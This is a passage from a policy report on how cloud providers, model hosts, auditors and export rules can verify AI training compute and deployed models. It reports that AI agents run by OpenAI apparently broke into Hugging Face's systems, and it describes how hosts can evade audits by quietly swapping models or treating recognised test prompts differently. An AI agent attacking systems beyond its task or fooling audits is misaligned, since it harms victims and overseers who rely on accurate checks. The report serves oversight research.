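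The provider can reduce false alarms by first using its bills to rule out jobs that used too little chip time to pass the legal threshold. A classifier that is almost useless for searching a whole cloud could be quite helpful for checking the jobs that remain. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 jobs passed the threshold, and all 20 reportable jobs are among them. The classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity would flag 19 of the 20 reportable jobs and only 9 of the other 180.

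Watching for longer also helps. Kimpson and colleagues developed a way to combine five-minute recordings over a day. They compare each recording with 5,000 simulated recordings of a data centre without a main training run, and give it a high score if it looks unusually like training. They multiply the scores together through the day and raise an alarm if the product passes 1,000. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, the method gave three false alarms. At that rate, the provider in the example would have about 15 false alarms.

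Observing a job for longer removes only errors that happen by chance. If a customer's bulk evaluation has the rhythm of training, that rhythm will persist, and the misleading evidence against the customer will grow. To avoid this mistake, the provider would have to learn about such jobs in advance or ask the customer.

It is also hard to show that a classifier has a specificity of 99.9 per cent. A common rule of thumb is that a classifier with no false alarms in n independent innocent jobs could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 3/n. A provider would therefore need about 3,000 innocent jobs without a false alarm. Rahman and Tajdari had 537 runs that were not training, and Gargiulo and Kulp had 420 such recordings. Even a perfect score on either set would leave open a false-alarm rate above 0.5 per cent.

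The provider must also decide how much evidence it needs before raising a flag. Rahman and Tajdari point out that a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run, while a cloud provider would probably prefer not to bother legitimate customers. A provider that sets its own threshold could truthfully report that it uses a classifier and still miss cases the regulator would want to see.

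A provider would do better to ask the customer about a flag than to publish it as a finding. It could investigate only the customers whose flags contradict what they declared.

### Training is not the same as reportable training

Even with a perfect classifier for training and inference, a provider could not tell whether a customer had crossed a legal threshold. The European guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is inference, and exclude the compute used for failed experiments, which is training.

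Reinforcement learning is even harder to classify as training or inference, because it mixes inference with updates to the weights. None of the three studies lists it among its ordinary training jobs, so their accuracy figures may not apply to a growing part of how developers improve models.

The provider can't fill the gap by measuring power more carefully either. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found with Nvidia A100 chips that power draw only weakly limits the amount of hidden computing.

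Workload classification is most useful for catching a simple false declaration. If a customer says it only answered users' questions on 20,000 chips, but the readings look like six weeks of training, the provider has good reason to demand an explanation. But if the customer says it trained several models below the threshold, the readings may match that declaration even if it is false.

Outside signals can also reveal a customer's confidential information. The MIT experiments worked because researchers could identify a neural network from a chip's readings. Gargiulo and Kulp cite other research that recovered the design of models, and even users' text, from physical signals. A provider that stored detailed recordings of these signals would hold some of the secrets it had promised not to inspect.

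### How a chip can vouch for a program

A customer could avoid much of this guesswork by proving what it ran. The most practical way is to run the code in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps code and data encrypted in memory so that other software on the machine, including the provider's, cannot read them. This is often called confidential computing. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the code it has loaded.

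Suppose a regulator wants to know how a developer's model performs on a secret set of questions about dangerous chemistry. The model runs on a rented machine, the developer does not want to hand over the weights, and the regulator does not want to reveal the questions. The check could work as follows:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip at the factory and publishes the information that others need to check its signatures.
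2. The developer and the regulator agree on a test program. Each calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
3. The provider's machine loads the program into the protected environment, and the chip calculates the hash of what it has loaded.
4. The regulator sends a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hash, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
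5. The regulator and the developer check the signature and confirm that the hash matches the agreed program. The developer then sends the key to its encrypted weights, and the regulator sends the key to its encrypted questions.
6. The program calculates a hash of the weights, runs the test and produces a signed result giving the score and the fingerprints of the model and the questions.

The regulator learns the score and which set of weights produced it. The provider has supplied the machine without seeing either side's secrets.

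A developer could use the same method for training. An approved program could record a hash of the training data, count the tokens and weights, and report the number of operations. It would then have the inputs that the provider lacks for the design formula. If the developer had to register its synthetic data and experiments with the program, the program could also apply the legal counting rules, but it could not identify synthetic text on its own.

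A hash identifies a program but does not show what the program does, so someone must read the code before approving it. Developers change their training code often, and each change produces a new hash. One solution would be to keep the measuring program small and separate, so that the regulator had to approve only that part. A hash of the training data does not reveal what the data contain either, but it commits the developer to one set of data. After an accident, a regulator could demand the data and use the hash to check that the developer had not replaced them.

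More seriously, an attestation covers only the job it describes. The customer in the example could produce a perfect attestation for its declared 15-day run and offer nothing for the other 45 days. The provider can compare the chip-hours in the attestations with the chip-hours it billed, and ask about the difference. If the customer also used another provider, the regulator would need to make the same comparison there.

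Attestation could also make workload classification more reliable. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chip readings are genuine. A cloud provider can protect the readings from its customer because it controls the underlying system on the machines it rents out, but a developer that owns its machines could alter the readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari call for chips whose readings the owner cannot change, a hardware signature on the readings with protection against replaying old ones, and proof that nobody has modified the monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues' paper on covert compute, such attested monitoring software does not yet exist. Until it does, the 98.2 per cent figure is of little help to a regulator checking a developer's own data centre.

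### Who has to be trusted

With attestation, the regulator no longer has to trust the developer's account of what it ran, but it must trust the chip maker to protect its signing keys and to secure its chips and the software it installs on them. Anyone who obtained a valid key could sign false statements. If researchers discovered a flaw, the maker might be able to fix it with an update, but the regulator would have to decide whether it still believed attestations made before the fix.

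The cloud provider also has physical access to the machine. Trusted execution environments are good at keeping out ordinary software and remote administrators, but protecting a computer from someone who can open it and connect equipment to it is harder. Security researchers have found weaknesses in several makers' products, including some that an attacker can use only with physical access. A regulator therefore cannot treat an attestation as independent of the cloud provider.

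Physical attacks on attestation are less of a concern when the developer rents its machines. The developer has the strongest motive to falsify a statement about its training, but the provider controls the hardware, so an attack would normally need the help of both companies. A developer that trains in its own data centre has both the motive and the access, so the regulator would have to add inspections or some other physical control before giving the attestation the same weight.

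The developer, in turn, worries that the provider could steal its weights, which may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. Attestation also helps with this, since the developer can refuse to unlock the weights until the chip has confirmed that the protected environment is running the right software. Developers may therefore adopt the technology for their own security before any regulator requires it, which would make a later legal duty cheaper to meet.

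### Rerunning part of the training

Proof-of-training methods check the training itself and rely less on a chip's signature. During training, the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used between them. It publishes hashes of these records so that it cannot change them later undetected. A verifier then repeats the training for a random sample of these intervals and checks that the resulting weights nearly match the saved ones.

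The verifier needs to repeat only a small part of the run. Suppose the developer divided its training into 1,000 intervals and falsified 100 of them. A verifier that repeated ten intervals would have about a 65 per cent chance of choosing at least one false one, and repeating 30 would raise that to about 96 per cent. But even a small part of a very large run takes a lot of computation. One per cent of 10^26 operations is 10^24, which would take 1,000 H100s about 33 days at 35 per cent utilisation.

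The saved records would also be large. To continue training from a given point, the verifier needs the weights and some additional numbers that the training method uses. For a model with 100 billion weights, at three four-byte numbers per weight, each saved copy would take up 1.2 terabytes, and 1,000 copies more than a petabyte. Because different chips can round results slightly differently, the verifier also has to decide how large a mismatch to accept.

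The main advantage of this method is that it tracks the model across providers. If the developer trained for ten days at one cloud and then moved to a second, the records would cover both periods. A verifier would have strong evidence about all the training that changed the weights if it had a continuous record up to the finished model and confirmed that the record began with newly generated random weights. It would still have to determine separately how much computing went into generating the data.

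The method works only if the developer cooperates. The developer must save the records during training and then give someone access to its data and weights, perhaps inside a trusted execution environment. A regulator could require this as a condition of releasing the model, but a cloud provider that suspected a customer could not use the method on its own.

### Mathematical proofs

With zero-knowledge proofs, a developer does not have to show anyone the weights. It first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. After running a calculation, it produces a mathematical proof that the result came from the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof, usually much faster than they could repeat the calculation, and they learn nothing else about the model. The regulator does not have to trust the provider or the maker of the chip that ran the calculation.

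Producing a proof generally takes many times more computing power than the calculation it covers, so a developer could use one for selected answers from a finished model more easily than for a training run of 10^26 operations. A valid proof also does not always show that the developer ran the full model it claims to have run, because of a known weakness in proofs of inference that Kimpson and colleagues cite in their paper on covert compute.

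In a proof of useful work, the operator shows that it performed at least a declared amount of computing. To enforce a compute threshold, however, a regulator needs evidence that the developer did no more than it declared, since a developer just below 10^26 operations has no reason to exaggerate its total. Cryptography can confirm the work a customer chooses to show, but somebody still has to count the chips to rule out additional work.

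## What can model hosts and deployment platforms check about a model in use?

A regulator can learn little about a model after its release from measurements of chips and training runs. The regulator may then want to know which version people are using, how many people are using it, and whether the developer's safeguards are still in place. The companies that store a model or serve it to users have some of this information, but no one type of company has all of it. A service that runs the model knows the most about it but may also have altered it. Outsiders can test for alterations at little expense by comparing the service's answers with those of the original model.

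### Who holds which facts

A regulator would find it useful to know which version of a model a service runs, where the model runs, how many people use it, what safeguards are in place, what has changed since release, and what has gone wrong. The version matters because a developer's safety test results apply only to the version it tested.

Some model hosts, such as Hugging Face's main site, store model files for download. Others run open models, whose weights anyone can download, and charge for each request. Among deployment platforms, a cloud catalogue such as Amazon Bedrock can offer both open models and closed ones, whose weights the developer does not publish. A router such as OpenRouter passes each request to one of many services that run models. Apps in an app store may rely on a model running elsewhere.

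| Fact | File repository | Service running open models | Cloud catalogue | Router | App store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact files | Exact files it loaded | Version the developer supplied | Model name requested | Version of the app only |
| Location | No | Yes | Usually | Which service received the request | No |
| Use | Downloads | Accounts and requests | Accounts and requests | Requests sent through it | Installations |
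| Safeguards | Developer's description | Filters it runs itself | Filters it runs itself | Filters it runs itself | App maker's description |
| Changes | New uploads | Changes it makes | New versions on offer | New model names | App updates |
| Incidents | Reports from users, attacks on its site | Misuse visible in its logs | Misuse visible in its logs | Misuse visible in its logs | Users' complaints |

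A repository's best evidence concerns which version of a model it hosts. It can publish a hash of each file and record when the developer replaced one. It has much less evidence about safeguards. The developer usually describes them in a model card, a page that accompanies the files, but the repository cannot tell whether people who download the model keep the safeguards in place.

How much a cloud provider knows about a model in its catalogue depends on its contract with the developer. If the provider runs the weights on its own machines, it can identify the exact files. If it only forwards requests to the developer, it can observe little more than the traffic. App store operators usually know the least, because an app maker can switch to a different model on its own servers without submitting a new version of the app.

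### Why downloads and requests do not count users

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, since a company may download it once and serve it to five million people, while an automated testing program may download it 5,000 times and serve nobody. People also modify the files and post them elsewhere. Open models spread from mainstream hosts to less regulated channels such as dark-web forums, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

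The update describes two ways to trace such copies. A developer can embed a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, in the weights. Researchers are also working on ways to tell whether one model is a fine-tuned version of another. Both methods could help an investigator who has a copy identify its origin, but they would not show how many other copies exist.

A service that runs a model can count requests, which is closer to counting use. But its customer is often another business. If a travel company answered a million travellers' questions through one account, the service would see one customer making many requests.

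OpenRouter publishes a ranking of models by the number of tokens they process for its customers. The ranking helps researchers choose popular models to study, but it leaves out usage that doesn't go through OpenRouter. A regulator could ask every company for its token total and add them up, but it would have to avoid counting a request twice when both the router and the service that answered it report it.

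### Contracts that leave the logs empty

Many business customers do not want a model service to keep their prompts, which may contain medical records or unreleased code. Some services therefore offer no-retention contracts, under which they delete the prompt and the answer after processing the request. They may still keep the account name, time, model name and number of tokens, which they need for billing.

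The remaining records are enough to count requests but not to investigate an incident. Suppose the police find that someone used a model to plan an attack. The service could confirm that a certain account sent 40 requests that day, but not what the user asked or whether the model refused. A safety filter can still check a request as it arrives, but nobody can go back and look for anything it missed.

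### Services that no outside platform handles

A developer can serve a model through its own website or app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, without using any of these platforms. The developer's cloud provider normally cannot see which version of the model the chips are running, so a regulator gets the version number from the developer.

OpenAI has supplied a code with its answers, called a system fingerprint, which its documentation says identifies the set-up that produced the answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports a test of these codes between March and May 2026, with 11,600 observations for each model name. The researchers sent the same prompt repeatedly and fixed the settings that control randomness. Every model name returned many different codes, none of which clearly dominated, and some codes appeared under more than one name. OpenAI now marks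 the code as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

Internal use is even less visible, because a developer can use a model in its own research before anyone outside the company has access. No host or platform has independent records to compare with the risk summaries that the American state laws require. Brundage and colleagues therefore want outside audits to include internal use. They also recommend continuous automated checks of how a model's public service behaves, since a change to the model can make an audit outdated within days.

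### Comparing a service's answers with the original

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question in different ways. An auditor therefore has to compare many answers from a service with many from the original model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to do this without the service's help.

The auditor chooses 20 to 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from both the service and the original weights. It then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts how often they have the same token or character in the same place. If S is the average number of matches, the distance between the two sources is:

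D = S(original, original) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(original, service)

Suppose two answers from the original model match in 20 places on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the original and an answer from the service also match in 20 places on average, the distance is zero. If they match in 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 10.

To test whether a distance of 10 is larger than chance would produce, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the random splits almost never produce a distance as large as 10, the service is probably running a different or modified model.

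Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had quantised some (stored the weights with fewer bits to save money) and changed others to leave a watermark in the text. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected a median of 77.4 per cent of the alterations, but it was much weaker at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In separate trials it detected every replacement by a different model, except when both models belonged to Meta's Llama family. For two such pairs, it detected about three-quarters of the replacements.

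They then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, each offering one of four Llama models. They counted a service as faithful if it matched Meta's published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 did not match, including all four from Perplexity and three of the four on Amazon Bedrock. The most expensive test cost 93 cents.

A failed test shows that the answers differ but not why. The company may have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a software error. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. The distances were only moderately correlated with differences in accuracy on programming tasks, so a failed test does not necessarily mean that the model is less capable.

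Only two of the nine companies had told customers about changes that could affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantisation but passed every test, either because it had not altered these services or because the test missed the change. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and says that no company saw the results before publication.

### Resellers

The results are worse among unofficial resellers, which claim to sell access to well-known closed models, often at lower prices or in countries where the developer does not offer them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 of these resellers by searching the code behind research papers. At least 187 papers had used one of the resellers.

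They tested 24 model services from three of the resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint check, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with the known answers of various models. Another three differed substantially from the official service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers.

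Zhang and colleagues say that a failed fingerprint check supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it, and that their results for three resellers may not apply to the other 14. They excluded routers and cloud catalogues that publicly document where requests go. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 resellers, so a regulator might not know whom to ask about a failed test.

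A later method recognised substitutions better. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its answers are stable but another model's are likely to differ. Across 16 commercial services, the method flagged all 155 substitutions that could have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms when the model was the same. These were controlled comparisons between known models, so they do not show how often resellers make such substitutions.

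### Following one service over time

A service may change its model after passing a test. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeats the test every few hours. It sends 800 short requests, converts each answer into a list of numbers and compares the results with an earlier set. It adds up the evidence from successive tests and records a change when the total passes a fixed level.

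The team tested the system on its own machines by changing one thing at a time: the model's family or version, the software that ran it, its quantisation, or the setting that controls how random its answers are. Every change showed up in the next fingerprint except a slight reduction in randomness, which took 18 fingerprints to detect, or 18 hours if checks were hourly.

They also monitored several companies that ran Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. In November 2025, the system detected no changes in Moonshot's own service but raised a new alarm at nearly every check of DeepInfra's. In December, it flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

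The Parasail case shows that the method can detect real events from outside, but also that a detected change may be unrelated to the model's weights. A regulator could respond to such an alarm by asking the host for its change records. If the host reported no changes in a month with several alarms, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

The same records can help establish where a model runs. Leshin and colleagues could match a Kimi K2 service to the company running it, because each company's service differed slightly from the others. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* presents a method for identifying the type of chip and software from a model's answers. Neither method shows which country the chips are in, so the regulator would have to rely on the host for that or inspect its data centre.

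### When the host is the party under test

In all these tests, the host was the party under suspicion. A host saves money if it runs a cheaper version of a model, and it may have altered the model without telling the developer. If a regulator relies on a host to confirm which model a developer has deployed, it therefore needs to check the host's statement separately.

A host that expects such checks can try to evade them. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites research showing that hosts can escape detection by quantising the model, replacing it for only some requests, or recognising standard test questions and treating them differently. It also cites evidence that fingerprint checks miss quantised versions of the right model. Statistical comparison is better suited to finding quantised versions.

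Replacing the model for only some requests is a particularly effective way to avoid detection. If a host sends a random 10 per cent of its requests to a cheaper model, the distance measured by Gao and colleagues' test would be only one-hundredth of that for a full replacement, because it falls with the square of the share replaced. An auditor would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the change. At the study's prices, that would still cost less than $100, but that many requests would be harder to disguise.

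The rank-based test sends each prompt only once, so the auditor can use ordinary questions and the audit is less conspicuous. For each prompt, the auditor generates about 100 answers from their own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by how likely the model was to produce each one. If the models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the rankings over many prompts. If they bunch together, the models probably differ.

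If the host cooperates, an auditor can check individual answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method in which the host and the auditor share a random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. The auditor can then regenerate an answer on its own copy of the model and check whether the two answers nearly match. Attestation could also identify the program and weights the host loaded, but the host would have to adopt it.

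These comparisons all need a trustworthy reference. Anyone can download one for an open model. For a closed model, the auditor has to get the reference from the developer's own service, as Zhang and colleagues did, and so cannot tell if the developer is serving everyone a different version from the one it tested for safety. A regulator could solve this by requiring the developer to deposit the tested weights, or a set of the tested model's answers, before release.

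Developers may let people try a new model under an invented name before they announce it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) points out that existing fingerprint methods need an earlier fingerprint or the developer's help, and neither is available for these previews. A platform offering the preview would normally know who supplied it, so the regulator would do better to ask the platform than to rely on fingerprinting.

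### How Hugging Face brought an incident to light

On 16 July 2026, the model host Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that AI agents had broken into part of its computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It had not hosted the model responsible, and it did not know which model that was or whether it was open or closed.

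According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an internal alert flagged unexpected behaviour by its agents during a security test, but OpenAI did not yet connect this to the attack. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files from its investigation, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. OpenAI concluded that its own agents had likely been involved.

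OpenAI made this public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If the two companies' records had not been matched, Hugging Face would have had a detailed account of the attack without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI would have known only about an internal security problem. A regulator with both sets of records could have made the same match.

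Hugging Face noticed the agents because they attacked its systems, so this is not evidence that hosts can monitor developers. Another victim might have kept poorer logs or stayed silent. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI used internally and did not intend to release, so no catalogue, router or app store would have had a record of it.

OpenAI also commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI. It asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The review therefore did not cover the warnings before 7 July or the discovery after 13 July. In its own report, OpenAI traces related behaviour by its agents back to May and acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.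 The public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of events outside the review period, although OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

### Identifiers and logs for agents

Hugging Face could see what the agents did, but not who was running them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had proposed ways to make such information available. An agent identifier would show a website that it was dealing with an AI agent, and could also include which model the agent used and who was responsible for it. An activity log would record what the agent received and did, so that an investigator could later reconstruct events. The paper also considered monitoring agents in real time, which would allow a company to stop one before it did more harm.

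These measures are easiest to apply when one company runs many agents on its own service. If users run agents on their own machines, someone else has to issue the identifiers and keep the logs. Chan and colleagues considered whether hardware and software suppliers could help, but warned that this could threaten users' privacy and concentrate power in a few companies.

Companies have since built parts of an identifier system, largely for commercial reasons. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a "card" that describes what it can do and how to contact it. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has developed a way for sites to check a cryptographic signature on an agent's requests, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests. A valid signature lets a website trace the request to the company that holds the signing key.

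Signatures work for operators that want websites to recognise their agents. An agent that escapes its operator's control, or whose operator wants to hide, can send unsigned requests. If it uses somebody else's credentials, the website may record its actions under that person's name. Websites could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but they would first have to distinguish it from human traffic.

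Activity logs are more useful in those cases, since the developer's systems can record an agent's actions whether or not the agent identifies itself to others. But the developer then holds the evidence about its own incident. It could publish a hash of each day's log so that an investigator could detect later changes, just as a developer using proof of training would publish hashes of its saved weights. The hashes would not reveal actions that the developer did not record.

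## Which laws make intermediaries collect this information, and which laws limit them?

Few laws require cloud providers, hosts and platforms to keep the records described so far, and fewer require them to tell a regulator how a customer trained a model. The strictest duties come from American export controls, which since November 2026 have required chip sellers and foreign data centres to find out who rents large amounts of computing power. The government wrote them to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies, so they are little help in checking what a developer in California or France has disclosed.

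Contracts, privacy law and the US Constitution limit how far a government could extend intermediaries' duties to collect and report information. They mainly protect the contents of a customer's work, and place fewer limits on reports of how many chips the customer uses and for how long.

### The proposal of January 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI would have made American cloud providers report on some of their customers. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) describes the draft rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, issued in January 2024 to carry out the order. Providers would have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with the potential to help in cyberattacks, including the customer's name, postal and email addresses, telephone numbers, internet addresses and source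 of payment. The draft also carried out an order from Donald Trump's first term on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers.

The draft asked providers for information they could not easily get. It covered only models that had both dangerous capabilities and certain technical features, such as tens of billions of weights. Lu objects that it did not explain how to establish those capabilities. A provider can count a customer's chips, but it would need to see the model, its training data or its test results to judge whether the model could help someone write malicious software.

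The draft had still not become a binding rule more than a year after Trump revoked Biden's order. In spring 2026, cloud providers had "no binding obligation" to verify their customers or share the information with the government, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a comment in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill with a broader duty, Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Anyone renting out a large computing cluster would have had to ask who a customer was and whether it intended to train a model covered by the bill, if the customer bought enough computing to do so. Unlike the federal draft, the bill included American customers. SB 53, which California passed a year later, has no such duty.

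### How Chinese companies came to rent the chips they could not buy

American export controls developed separately from these proposals. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to export advanced AI chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

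The bureau had earlier advised, however, that a company renting out computing power was not exporting anything, since it sent the user no hardware, software or technology. Chinese companies could apparently use chips in Malaysia or Singapore that they could not lawfully buy. According to National Law Review (2026), several South-East Asian countries rose quickly up the list of the largest importers of advanced American chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

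The Biden administration tried twice to supervise foreign data centres more closely. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a faster route for approved data centres to obtain chips. Applicants might have to provide detailed information about their customers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024). The bureau's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, went much further. It changed the controls on advanced chips, set up a worldwide licensing system, and controlled the export of some closed models' weights.

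The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that the withdrawal also ended the route for approved data centres. That route could have been a source of customer information.

During this period, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services. Reuters journalists discovered this by reading Chinese procurement documents, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Amazon may have known who its customer was, and under the bureau's earlier advice it may have had no duty to report the rental. The public learned of it only because the university left records that journalists could find, and a private company renting the same chips might have published none.

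### What section 744.24 requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must obey it even though the bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order.

The main provision on rented computing is the new section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or one of 19 other countries under an American arms embargo, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is restricted too. The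 bureau decides each licence application individually.

In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely. A note to section 744.24 sets out what a seller must do to show that it lacked knowledge, so that it cannot avoid the rule by asking no questions. As National Law Review explains, the seller must obtain enough information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt or obtain a licence before shipping.

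Suppose a seller wants to ship 2,000 H100s to a new data centre in Norway. The data centre shows that it checks who owns its customers and says that one of them, a Chinese company, will rent 500 of the chips. That is below the threshold of about 758 H100s, so the seller can ship without a licence under this section. The seller must warn the data centre that a later change could require a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

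Six months later, the Chinese company asks for 300 more. The data centre now needs a licence itself because the bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the duty falls on whoever holds the chips, even a company that took no part in the original sale.

Data centres that already served restricted companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and applying by then is not enough, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The rule sets this deadline for providers of a "significant volume" of computing power but, according to the law firm, does not define the phrase. The bureau may mean the same threshold, but the operator of a data centre just below it cannot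 be sure whether the deadline applies.

Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States. A chip in Virginia has not been exported, so the section does not restrict a Chinese company that rents it. American cloud companies have no such exemption for the data centres they operate abroad.

### The threshold in chips and operations

The bureau measures computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 using 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, and the threshold is 12 million. National Law Review calculates that a data centre would pass it with 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s.

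TPP takes the length of the numbers into account, so unlike a count of FLOP, it doesn't depend on the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each number is half as long, so its TPP stays the same. A data centre can therefore work out a customer's TPP without knowing which format the customer uses.

The threshold can be converted into the terms of the AI Act. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP corresponds to a peak of 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations per second. At 35 per cent utilisation, the time needed to reach 10^25 FLOP is:

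10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.35) ≈ 3.8 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.2 years

With 8-bit numbers, it would take about seven months. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 with 16-bit numbers would take about 12 years.

Section 744.24 therefore applies to much smaller customers than the laws on frontier models do. To reach 10^25 operations in 90 days, a company would need about 3,700 H100s, nearly five times the export threshold. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example are about 26 times the threshold. The threshold is low partly because the bureau also wants to limit the running of advanced models, which can take fewer chips than training them.

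The rule adds together the computing power that restricted companies can use across "linked data centres", whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. An operator cannot avoid a licence by giving a Chinese company 400 H100s at each of two linked sites. But if the Chinese company rents 700 from each of two unconnected operators, it has 1,400 chips and both operators may still be below the threshold.

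According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also leaves unclear whether an operator must add up the chips of unrelated customers. If three Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s at one site, the total would be about 14.2 million TPP, but each would have about 4.7 million. The firm advises operators to record the counting method they use.

### Knowing who rents and knowing what they train

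The new rule gives data centres a strong reason to verify customers' names and ownership, which are easy to falsify. According to the preamble, the ownership checks are meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off businesses.

But the rule asks for little of the other information needed to check a developer's disclosures.

| Information | Does section 744.24 lead anyone to collect it? |
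|---|---|
| Who the customer is and who owns it | Yes |
| Number and type of chips | Yes, for restricted customers |
| Hours of use | Only enough to notice a change |
| Utilisation | No |
| Model trained and total operations | No, although some uses matter |

Suppose a Californian developer rents 20,000 H100s in Norway for 60 days. Once the data centre establishes that no restricted company owns the developer or will benefit from its work, it has complied with the rule, whether the developer trains one model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations or four smaller ones. The bureau does not automatically receive the results of the checks, because the note requires the seller only to have them available.

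How the chips are used does matter in two situations. A data centre can serve a restricted company without a licence if it provides computing only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that chooses products for an online shop, and the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the system must do nothing else and must not generate new content. A provider relying on this exemption would have to know that its customer was not also training a language model.

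In the other situation, a data centre rents chips to an intermediate customer, such as a company in Japan that trains a model for a Chinese client. The access can still count. Helping to train a model for a restricted company, or supplying such a company with a model, can also count. The data centre would have to ask what its customer does for clients, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may give it no right to an answer.

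The rule could still help a regulator with a different purpose. To compare a restricted customer's access with the threshold, a data centre must record how many chips of each type the customer can use. These records supply N and H in the European Commission's formula for estimating compute. If the data centre also reported the rental dates, a regulator could calculate an upper limit on the customer's operations. Such reporting would need a new legal duty but hardly any new measurement, and the duty could cover every large customer regardless of nationality.

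### Suppliers go further than the law

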